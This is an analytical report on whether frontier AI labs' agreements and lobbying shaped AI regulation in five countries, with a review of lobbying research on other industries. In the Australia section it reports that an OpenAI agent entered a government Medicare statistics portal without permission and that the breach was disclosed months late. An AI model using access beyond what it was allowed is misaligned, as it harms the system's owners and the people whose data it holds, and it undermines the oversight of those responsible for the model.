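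The procurement clauses keep future competitions formally open, but the agreements can still lead to government work. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since DSIT might have chosen Anthropic anyway. Before OpenAI signed, a government tool called Consult was already using its GPT-4o model to sort the public's responses to consultations, as DSIT noted in its announcement. Experts still made the important decisions.

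None of the four agreements has a confidentiality clause, yet little is public about the talks that led to them. More is known about Australia's talks because a freedom of information request produced the briefings and some emails. Officials blacked out parts of these, including one of the two points under the heading "What they want".

### Five countries compared

The table covers the country whose rules have moved furthest from the original plan and others whose rules have moved less. Only some of the contacts led to an agreement.

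| Country | Main contacts and agreements | Rule planned | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Altman met Rishi Sunak, May 2023; memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Law on developers of the most powerful models, promised in July 2024 | No AI bill by early December 2026 | Relations with the Trump administration; fear of losing access to models |
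| Japan | Altman met Fumio Kishida, April 2023; OpenAI office, April 2024; Anthropic agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 2025 | Ruling-party outline with duties and penalties for large developers, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act without fines, May 2025 | Preference for voluntary guidance; slow take-up of AI |
| South Korea | Altman met Yoon Suk Yeol, June 2023; OpenAI memorandum with the science ministry, October 2025 | General AI law, under discussion in parliament by early 2023 | AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, with at least a year before any fines | Objections from Korean start-ups; national ambitions in AI |
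| Australia | Ministers met the Tech Council, May 2025, and Anthropic, August 2025 and February 2026; memorandum, April 2026 | Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, September 2024 | Guardrails shelved in December 2025; safety regulator announced in November 2026 | New minister; advice from the Productivity Commission; a breach by an OpenAI agent |
| Brazil | Altman visited Rio de Janeiro, May 2023; OpenAI announced a São Paulo office, August 2025 | Bill with risk classes and individual rights, May 2023 | Senate passed an amended bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies | Opposition senators; artists and publishers |

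Japan's law became lighter between the outline and the final text, but a single meeting between Altman and a prime minister ten months before the outline explains very little of the change. Japan had relied on voluntary AI guidance for years. Its copyright law had allowed most training on protected works since 2019, so the labs did not need to ask for the exemption they wanted elsewhere.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act nine months before OpenAI signed a memorandum with the science ministry, so the memorandum cannot explain what is in the law. The law also took effect on schedule, less than four months after the signing. The delay in fines helped every company the law covers, including OpenAI, but Korean start-ups had been complaining loudly that they were not ready. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would matter little to a frontier lab.

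At the urging of opposition senators, Brazil's Senate gave technology companies a concession by taking the algorithms that social networks use to recommend posts off the high-risk list. Against the companies' wishes, it kept a right to payment for authors whose works developers use in training. The social media change mattered much more to Meta and Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic, so "the AI companies" is too broad a category for judging who benefited.

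### Britain's missing AI bill

Of the five, Britain has signed the most agreements with frontier labs, but its promised law on them has not appeared. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which listed its planned laws, the new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the law would make the labs' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

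In February 2025 Kyle signed the memorandum with Amodei. When the government published the text, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that month journalists reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament. The agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind came after that. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, and IAPP (2026), the association of privacy professionals, described AI legislation as "conspicuously absent". DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government instead offered "sandboxing" powers, which let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

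In 2025 Britain therefore got a voluntary version of what Kyle had meant to make compulsory. This is the best argument that the agreements helped to displace the law, since a minister who already has access to models may feel less need to legislate for it. But the sequence does not prove this, because labs had been giving AISI access to some models before the 2024 election and Labour had promised to legislate anyway. No draft bill has been published, so it cannot be checked for a company's wording. The memoranda contain no request for a delay.

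The American government is at least as likely an explanation. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology agreement with Washington, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America and the Government of the United Kingdom*. It includes joint promotion of AI exports, from chips to models, and closer work between the two countries' testing institutes. A British law that burdened American labs would have fit poorly with that agreement.

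Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has promised a "new global code" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). But the government is still seeking new powers through a clause it tabled in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament could still change the clause.

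Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December 2026, when asked about calls for a law on frontier AI, that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and argued that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian.

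Structural power seldom leaves a record, but in this case a cabinet minister described the fear on television. The testing agreements may add to that fear, because Britain now has early access that it could lose. But Reynolds was explaining the policy of December 2026, and his reasons may not be the ones that stopped Kyle's bill in 2025.

His prediction is also open to doubt. The labs still sell in the EU and in the three American states that have passed frontier AI laws. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, though, and companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the clearest recent loss of access, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, resulted from American export controls, not British law.

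Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee disagrees with Reynolds about relying on goodwill. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. It agrees with Reynolds that most of the leading developers are outside the country's legal reach, but its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, says that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

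### Copyright and training data in Britain

The companies have had less success on copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed to let developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception, as its letter to the White House showed, while musicians, writers and publishers thought the proposal already went too far. Members of the House of Lords supported them and delayed a data bill for weeks in 2025, demanding that developers disclose the works they had used.

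As of October 2026, developers still needed a licence to train on other people's works in Britain. Narayan has used this to argue against an AI bill. He told an audience at the Labour conference that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, so Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement. A developer can train lawfully on its own or licensed material, and one that trains on other material risks a civil lawsuit but probably not a criminal charge.

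The law also has limited reach. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A lab can train a model in the United States and sell it in London, so the creative industries' success mainly deprives labs of the chance to train in Britain. This also hurts the government, which wants data centres there.

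### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia is the better case for studying how rules soften, because each step has a date. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and a right for people to challenge AI decisions about them. The proposal received more than 300 responses, and industry warned that the rules could hold back productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

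Husic lost his post in a deal between Labor's factions after the May 2025 election. That month his successor, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, met Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, which argued that existing regulation was enough. DIGI, a group representing Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple, made the same argument in public. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails and using AI-specific rules only as a last resort. In December the government published a National AI Plan without the guardrails.

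The companies put their position on record, a ministerial meeting followed, and policy then moved towards that position. *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations that is very critical of the government, concedes that the meeting does not prove the companies decided the outcome. As IAPP pointed out, the government's consultation page says that feedback on the guardrails from industry and other respondents partly informed the plan.

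"We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," Husic told the broadcaster's Four Corners programme, according to ABC News (2026). He said the government was already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws and wanted to avoid another fight. Ayres denies that the Trump administration influenced the decision and points to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s as proof that the government will regulate technology companies. Both have a stake in their accounts, since Husic lost his job and his policy, and Ayres made the decision. Academics at the University of Melbourne gave another explanation, writing that leaving the legal system alone made sense for a plan whose main goal was to attract data centres.

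Anthropic's memorandum came four months after the government dropped the guardrails, so it cannot have caused that decision. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Australian Government, 2026), an official's note among the released papers, describes the memorandum as the first arrangement under the National AI Plan. Charlton had met Anthropic in the United States in August 2025, when the guardrails were still undecided, but the papers do not show whether they discussed them. After dropping the guardrails, the government sought investment from Anthropic, which is the first aim listed in the briefing for ministers.

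The emails also show the government making a request of Anthropic. In March 2026 a senior official, Simon Writer, told Anthropic's Michael Sellitto that the government wanted the memorandum to recognise its proposed expectations for data centres. In the signed text, Anthropic supports those expectations and promises to align its Australian operations with them. However, Anthropic had already been consulted on the expectations, so part of what it accepted may have been its own advice. Officials blacked out the passages that might show whether it was.

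### Australia refuses, then regulates

The government has not given way on copyright, even with investment at stake. In October 2025 it rejected the Tech Council's proposal for an exemption that would let companies train on Australian works. Industry sources told Four Corners that Anthropic wanted five gigawatts of new computing capacity in Australia by 2030 to help train its models, and 20 gigawatts in the longer term. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist, said the larger figure would mean about 60% more electricity generation than the country has now. Anthropic would not comment on the numbers. Farquhar argued that nobody can train a model in Australia under the present law without a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world".

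Ayres told the programme that the government would not change its position, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed this a month later. In his national framework of July 2026, Albanese promised that creators would keep control of their work. He also announced mandatory standards for data centres on energy, water and the cost of grid connections, with legislation to follow in 2027. Anthropic had voluntarily accepted expectations on data centres in April, so its agreement preceded a binding rule on the same subject rather than replacing one.

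Australia's government took up safety duties for frontier labs again only after an accident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay, and OpenAI apologised. Within weeks the government was considering compulsory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026).

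On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and legally binding standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. An Associated Press story, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026), which ABC News in the United States carried, reports that the government had yet to set the penalties. The AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic had agreed to work with in April, would assess models independently, and companies that refused could be punished. Officials are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's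 Medicare breach* (2026).

The plan goes against what the Tech Council and DIGI argued in 2025. It may bother the labs less than their trade associations, since Anthropic and OpenAI both supported compulsory audits in Illinois. Unions also wanted it, and the ACTU welcomed the announcement the same day in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. But the breach is the most likely cause. The July framework was largely about data centres, copyright, education and jobs, while the duties announced in November closely follow what had gone wrong with OpenAI. Access to the prime minister did not protect the company, and Altman's conversation with Albanese was about its failure.

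### Which came first

Governments that already favour light rules may be the ones that seek agreements, in which case the agreement results from the policy rather than causing it. Australia fits this description. The British case is less clear, because Kyle signed with Anthropic while the bill was still officially planned, but his government was already looking to AI for growth. Simply counting the countries that signed and then regulated lightly would not distinguish this preference from the companies' influence.

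Five countries are too few to separate the possible causes, particularly when most of them changed leaders, faced pressure from Washington and wanted data centres in the same two years. But an agreement does not guarantee lasting light regulation, since Australia announced its regulator seven months after signing with Anthropic, and South Korea's law took effect after OpenAI's memorandum. An agreement is also not necessary for rules to soften, since Australia dropped the guardrails before it had one, and Japan passed a law without fines before signing with Anthropic.

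OpenAI's European partners offer a slightly better test. Estonia, Greece, Italy and Slovakia joined its education programme, but the EU sets most of their AI rules, so a national deal can affect the law mainly through that country's vote in the Council. Researchers could check whether those four governments argued for lighter rules after they joined, compared with similar members that did not join. The two groups might still have differed before the deals, because a government that invites ChatGPT into its schools probably already liked the technology.

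Australia's legislation for 2027 will be easier to study than anything in the past two years if officials publish the companies' submissions alongside each draft. The emails released so far cover only one memorandum, and someone had to file a request to obtain them.

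## Lobbying and diplomacy by earlier industries

Research on lobbying by older industries has much larger samples than any comparison of a few countries' AI rules. Political scientists and economists have followed hundreds of lobbying efforts on energy, trade, health and consumer rules, and in one case ran an experiment. None of this research covered AI labs, but it gives a base rate for judging claims about them.

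### An experiment on donors

Donors may get meetings because they give money, or they may give to politicians who would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated these explanations with an experiment in the summer of 2013. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical, and studied 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet backed the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting, and CREDO Action emailed the office to request one. The emails described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

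Similar shares of offices agreed to meet donors (48%) and constituents (43%), but donors more often met senior people. Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff at 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for constituents. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap in meetings with members of Congress alone, 7.8% against 2.4%, is less certain.

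The emails never said that the visitors had given money to the politician they asked to meet, so a company that has just spent millions on an election could expect better access. But a meeting does not guarantee influence. Nine members signed up to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, which is too few to show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. The offices may also have taken "donor" as a sign that the visitors knew or cared more about the subject.

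In a later experiment, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had better access. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* tested how municipalities in five American states complied with freedom of information requests. The two results are compatible, because towns are legally required to answer such requests, while members of Congress can decline a meeting.

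The 2013 experiment is a good reason to take the AI industry's political donations seriously, even though the donations elected few candidates. It probably applies more to the smaller companies than to the famous ones, since Altman was already meeting heads of government in 2023, before the industry's large donations began.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Journalists and researchers tend to study lobbying campaigns that made news, which are often the successful ones. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, wanted a random sample of what lobbyists do. They drew organisations from the federal disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers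 in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for four years.

Most of the lobbying for change failed. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four years. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together, and compared the sides' money, lobbyists, members and other resources. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is about what chance would produce. One reason is that rich and poor groups often want the same thing. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on calls, for example, recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans. Another is that a strong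 campaign brings out strong opponents. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. That side won six of the seven cases in which it was defending existing policy, and five of the twelve in which it wanted change.

The president had more influence on policy than money did. With other factors held constant, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

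Money may still matter in politics despite these figures. Existing policy includes whatever business won in earlier rounds, so a company that only keeps what it has may be doing very well. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that business groups have the resources to fight on many issues at once, while citizen groups have to save their effort for the biggest. Business could therefore come out ahead overall even if the two sides did equally well on each issue. The sample also omits problems that no lobbyist was working on, and probably has too few disputes that took place entirely inside an agency or a court.

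The campaign for preemption looks fairly ordinary compared with this record. Its supporters wanted a change and faced well-connected opponents, so their failure in 2025 is only weak evidence that the AI industry lacks influence.

### Energy companies and the odds of a new law

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying changes a proposal's chances of becoming law. The study covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 (8.4%) became law. Kang tracked each policy across bills by comparing their wording, because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed with an energy bill and then passed in the 2008 bank rescue. Supporters of AI preemption tried something similar when they moved from the budget bill to the defence bill, so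 a researcher who follows only one bill could easily record the wrong result.

Because disclosure reports don't break spending down by policy, Kang built a mathematical model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each keep spending on a policy until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. Kang then fitted the model to the coalitions' total spending and the policies that passed to estimate the effect of the spending.

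On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.054 percentage points, but the coalitions earned an estimated return of 137% to 152% on their spending because the policies were so valuable. The coal coalition valued the average policy at $802 million, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of success would be worth about $800,000. It spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Lobbying can therefore be a good investment for a company even if it hardly affects what the legislature does, which is one solution to Tullock's puzzle of why companies spend so little on politics.

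Kang estimated that spending against a policy worked better than spending for one. If a single coalition spent $3 million, it would raise the chances of a policy otherwise certain to fail by 0.05 percentage points, but lower the chances of one otherwise certain to pass by about 1.2 points. The second figure has a wide margin of error, and the difference may disappear if the model assumes a different relationship between spending and success.

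Lobbying can have a large effect on one policy even if its average effect across hundreds is small. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and failed in the Senate in 2010. According to EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, they used a prediction market to estimate how much the bill would raise or lower each company's value, then compared those estimates with the company's lobbying spending. They concluded that lobbying had cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, according to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Firms that expected to lose from the bill also lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain.

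A frontier AI bill probably resembles Waxman–Markey more than it does the average energy policy, because a few very rich companies have a great deal at stake in it. The small average effect Kang found is therefore poor evidence that lobbying made no difference to a bill like SB 1047. Kang's model also covers only policies that reached Congress. Kang warns that lobbying may affect which proposals get that far, and that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups may keep some off the agenda.

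### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

A new American law has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. In California, SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature over opposition, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Legislators also have little time, so a proposal can fail because they never get to it. And opponents can easily argue that nobody knows what the new law would do.

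The advantage belongs to whoever is defending the existing rules, and the side defending them can change. Before 2024, a company that disliked the EU AI Act could hope that negotiators would fail to agree. Once the Act was law, its requirements would take effect on schedule unless the EU amended it in time, so companies that wanted a delay needed new legislation, which they got.

Unlike in Congress, most proposals in the EU become law, because the Commission tries to propose only what can pass (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015). Companies that prefer no regulation are therefore at a disadvantage as soon as a proposal appears. The 2015 paper, *Interest group success in the European Union*, draws on interviews with Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and covers the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on 112 disputed points. Citizen groups generally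 came closer to getting what they wanted than business did. Business did better when there was little conflict or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

This pattern fits the AI rules quite well. The companies could not stop the AI Act, and they lost on the copyright summary, which authors and publishers cared about. They made some of their clearest gains in the code of practice, which appointed experts drafted and Parliament never voted on. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes a similar effect when the Commission is still deciding what to work on. Citizen groups have an advantage at that stage only if they attract media attention, and business does worse when it is in the news.

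Dür and colleagues measured success, which can be luck, and they did not cover proposals that companies had kept off the agenda.

### Coalitions in Brussels

Heike Klüver, a German political scientist, argues that it is a mistake to study lobbyists one at a time. In *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"; Klüver 2012), she used a program called Wordfish, which places texts along a single line by comparing how often they use particular words. She analyzed 2,696 submissions to European Commission consultations on 56 proposals, along with the Commission's first paper, its formal proposal and the final law. She counted groups on the same side of the first paper as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other, and counted a group as successful if the policy moved in its direction.

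Klüver then measured how much information each coalition had supplied by counting the words in its submissions, after removing contact details, quotations and common words. For each extra percentage point in a coalition's share of the information, its members' odds of success rose by 2.2% while the Commission was drafting and by 1.8% while the Council and Parliament were deciding. If a coalition increased its share from 50% to 60%, a member with an even chance of success in the drafting stage would then have a chance of about 55%.

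*The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver, 2011), which uses the same consultations, found that success depended on how large a coalition was compared with its opponents and how much attention the issue attracted. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect. This conflicts with Dür and colleagues' finding that citizen groups do better than business, perhaps because their study scored each disputed point separately, while Klüver placed a whole proposal on a single scale.

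Counting words is a crude way to measure information, and a coalition might write more because it already expects to win. The consultations also miss groups that lobby only in private, as Voltolini (2013) points out in a review of Klüver's book *Lobbying in the European Union*. The results are still a reason not to credit one lab with a change that many others wanted. When OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, it was on the same side as Google, Microsoft and the American government, and their papers may have mattered as much as its own.

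Early lobbying success does not always last. In nine of the 42 cases that Klüver could follow to the end, the policy moved one way during drafting and the other way before it became law. The copyright terms in the EU's code of practice changed in a similar way.

### Four cases from technology

The technology industry dealt directly with governments for years before ChatGPT. In one of the four cases below, the government initiated the contact.

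| Case | Request | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, 2012 to 2016 | Companies wanted looser duties and lower fines | Meetings with members of the European Parliament, and ready-made amendments | A strict law, with higher maximum fines than the Commission had proposed |
| Digital Geneva Convention, from 2017 | Microsoft wanted a treaty against state cyberattacks on civilians | Speeches to governments, and work with France | No treaty, but a non-binding declaration |
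| Denmark's technology ambassador, from 2017 | Denmark wanted regular contact with large technology companies | A diplomatic post in Silicon Valley | Regular contact, and no rule that anyone can trace to it |
| Free Basics in India, 2015 to 2016 | Facebook wanted to keep offering free access to selected websites | Meetings with the prime minister, and a mass campaign aimed at the regulator | A ban |

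### Copied amendments on data protection

The European Commission proposed what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. Companies including Facebook and Google lobbied heavily against parts of it, and Parliament faced more than 3,000 proposed amendments, according to Dür and colleagues. In early 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and a group of German data journalists launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared the amendments with lobbying papers. The comparison showed that members of Parliament had copied passages word for word from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. Some had also copied from digital rights groups.

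Copied text is much better evidence than similar text because it shows who wrote the amendment, but many of these amendments did not become law. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made privacy a popular cause, and the following March Parliament adopted its version of the data protection law by 621 votes to 10. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the final law allows up to 4%. Companies did gain on some practical points, such as the deadline for reporting a data breach, which went from 24 hours to 72, although the EU's data protection supervisor had also recommended a longer one.

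One of the more successful interventions came before the European Commission published its draft of the General Data Protection Regulation. The Financial Times reported in 2013 that the Commission had removed a clause restricting the transfer of Europeans' data to foreign authorities after American officials lobbied against it. Parliament restored the clause after the Snowden leaks, and the final law contains a version of it.

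Researchers could repeat LobbyPlag's comparison for AI laws. The table of suggested wording that Meta sent to EU governments in 2023 would be a good place to start, since it is already set out clause by clause. If a sentence from the table also appeared in a government's negotiating paper, that would be stronger evidence than anything yet published about how the AI Act's text changed.

### Microsoft's treaty and the Paris Call

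In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. States would promise not to launch cyberattacks on companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks.

Smith took the idea to the United Nations in Geneva that autumn, but no group of governments began negotiating such a treaty, and the states with the best hackers had the least reason to give them up. In November 2018 Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Microsoft had helped to prepare. It contains nine principles that governments, companies and other organisations can endorse, but it has no enforcement mechanism. More than 50 governments supported it at the start. The United States joined in 2021, but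 Russia and China did not.

Microsoft had wanted a binding treaty between states but got a nonbinding declaration. Its influence on even that declaration is unclear, because UN experts from 20 countries had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a similar document. A president can announce a declaration the day companies agree to it, whereas a treaty or statute needs the consent of many people who did not take part in the negotiations.

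### Denmark sends an ambassador

Denmark announced in early 2017 that it would appoint an ambassador to the technology industry, the first country to do so. The diplomat Casper Klynge opened the office in Silicon Valley that year, with colleagues in Copenhagen and Beijing. Denmark reasoned that some companies now affected Danes' lives as much as many countries did, so the foreign ministry should deal with them in a similar way.

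The effect of Denmark's tech ambassador post is hard to determine. Denmark opposed an EU tax on digital companies' revenue in 2018 and 2019, which pleased Silicon Valley, but so did Ireland, Sweden and Finland. Small countries that depend on exports had their own reasons to fear such a tax, including the risk that larger countries would start taxing their companies in the same way. The office made no single request that a researcher could compare with a later law, and much of its work was gathering information. In 2020 Klynge left to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. Nothing suggests that he had favoured Microsoft as ambassador, but such a post also trains people whom the companies will want to hire.

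### Free Basics

Free Basics was a Facebook service that let people use a selection of websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook launched it in India in 2015 with the mobile operator Reliance Communications, at first as Internet.org. Critics objected that Facebook would decide which websites poor people could visit, and that Indian start-ups would have to compete with free rivals.

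Facebook had excellent access to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Mark Zuckerberg had met him in Delhi in 2014, and Modi visited Facebook's headquarters in September 2015. That December, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a prewritten message. Of the 2.4 million responses, almost 1.9 million supported Facebook's Free Basics service, and most of those used the same few words.

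India's telecom regulator had asked four specific questions, and the messages that Facebook prompted its users to send did not answer them. The regulator told Facebook that the campaign had turned the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". On 8 February 2016 it banned internet providers from charging different prices for different content, and Facebook withdrew its Free Basics service from India within days.

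Facebook was defending a service that already existed, and it still lost. Defenders of existing policy usually have an advantage because many people have to agree before anything changes, but here a single regulator could decide on its own, and Modi's goodwill had little influence on it. The campaign also shows a limit to Klüver's theory that information brings success, because nearly two million copies of one message contain very little information. Frontier labs have rarely tried mass campaigns like this, though ChatGPT's huge number of users would make one easy to organise.

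### Paying for research

Tobacco is the standard example of an industry that paid for research to delay rules. In January 1954 American cigarette companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health. The body they set up gave grants for over four decades. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking, and the Food and Drug Administration got general authority over tobacco only in 2009. The companies' powerful friends in Congress also contributed to the delay.

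Casper and colleagues compare AI companies with tobacco companies, as do Birhane and colleagues in a list of tactics based on those of the tobacco industry. The memo matters to this comparison because funding alone doesn't reveal a company's purpose. Researchers know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits and leaks brought out their internal papers, and nobody has published a similar memo from a frontier lab. The labs also fund and publish research on the dangers of their own products, and in 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cigarette executives, by contrast, were still denying in 1994 that nicotine was addictive. To show that a lab was using research to delay a rule, a critic would need evidence that it had buried unwelcome results or paid for studies it knew to be misleading.

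### How frontier labs differ

Kang counted 559 companies and associations that reported lobbying in the energy sector, but there are only about half a dozen frontier AI labs, too few for statistical methods like Kang's to work on them alone. A small group can act together more easily, which should make it more effective. For example, six companies could agree to the White House accord in a single document. But a small group's disagreements are also more visible to legislators.

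Governments also depend on the labs as suppliers, as they have long depended on suppliers of oil and electricity. But a lab can respond to a law it dislikes by declining to release a model in that country or by ending officials' early access, whereas a power company cannot easily remove its power stations. In the congressional experiment, visitors competed for a politician's time, but officials often seek meetings with frontier labs, as Denmark did. A long list of meetings may therefore reflect a government's needs as much as a company's lobbying. Labs also depend on governments, as Anthropic found when Washington imposed export controls on its models.

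The third difference is that the labs' leaders publicly ask for regulation, although other technology companies did so earlier. Microsoft asked for a treaty in 2017, and Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in the Washington Post in 2019. Most of the studies above treat a company as either for or against a proposal, but a lab may want a bill's disclosure rules and oppose its liability clause. A general call for legislation also carries little risk for a company, because most proposed laws never pass. Support for a particular bill that is close to passing and would burden the company is much better evidence of what it wants. Anthropic and OpenAI gave that kind of support to the Illinois audits.
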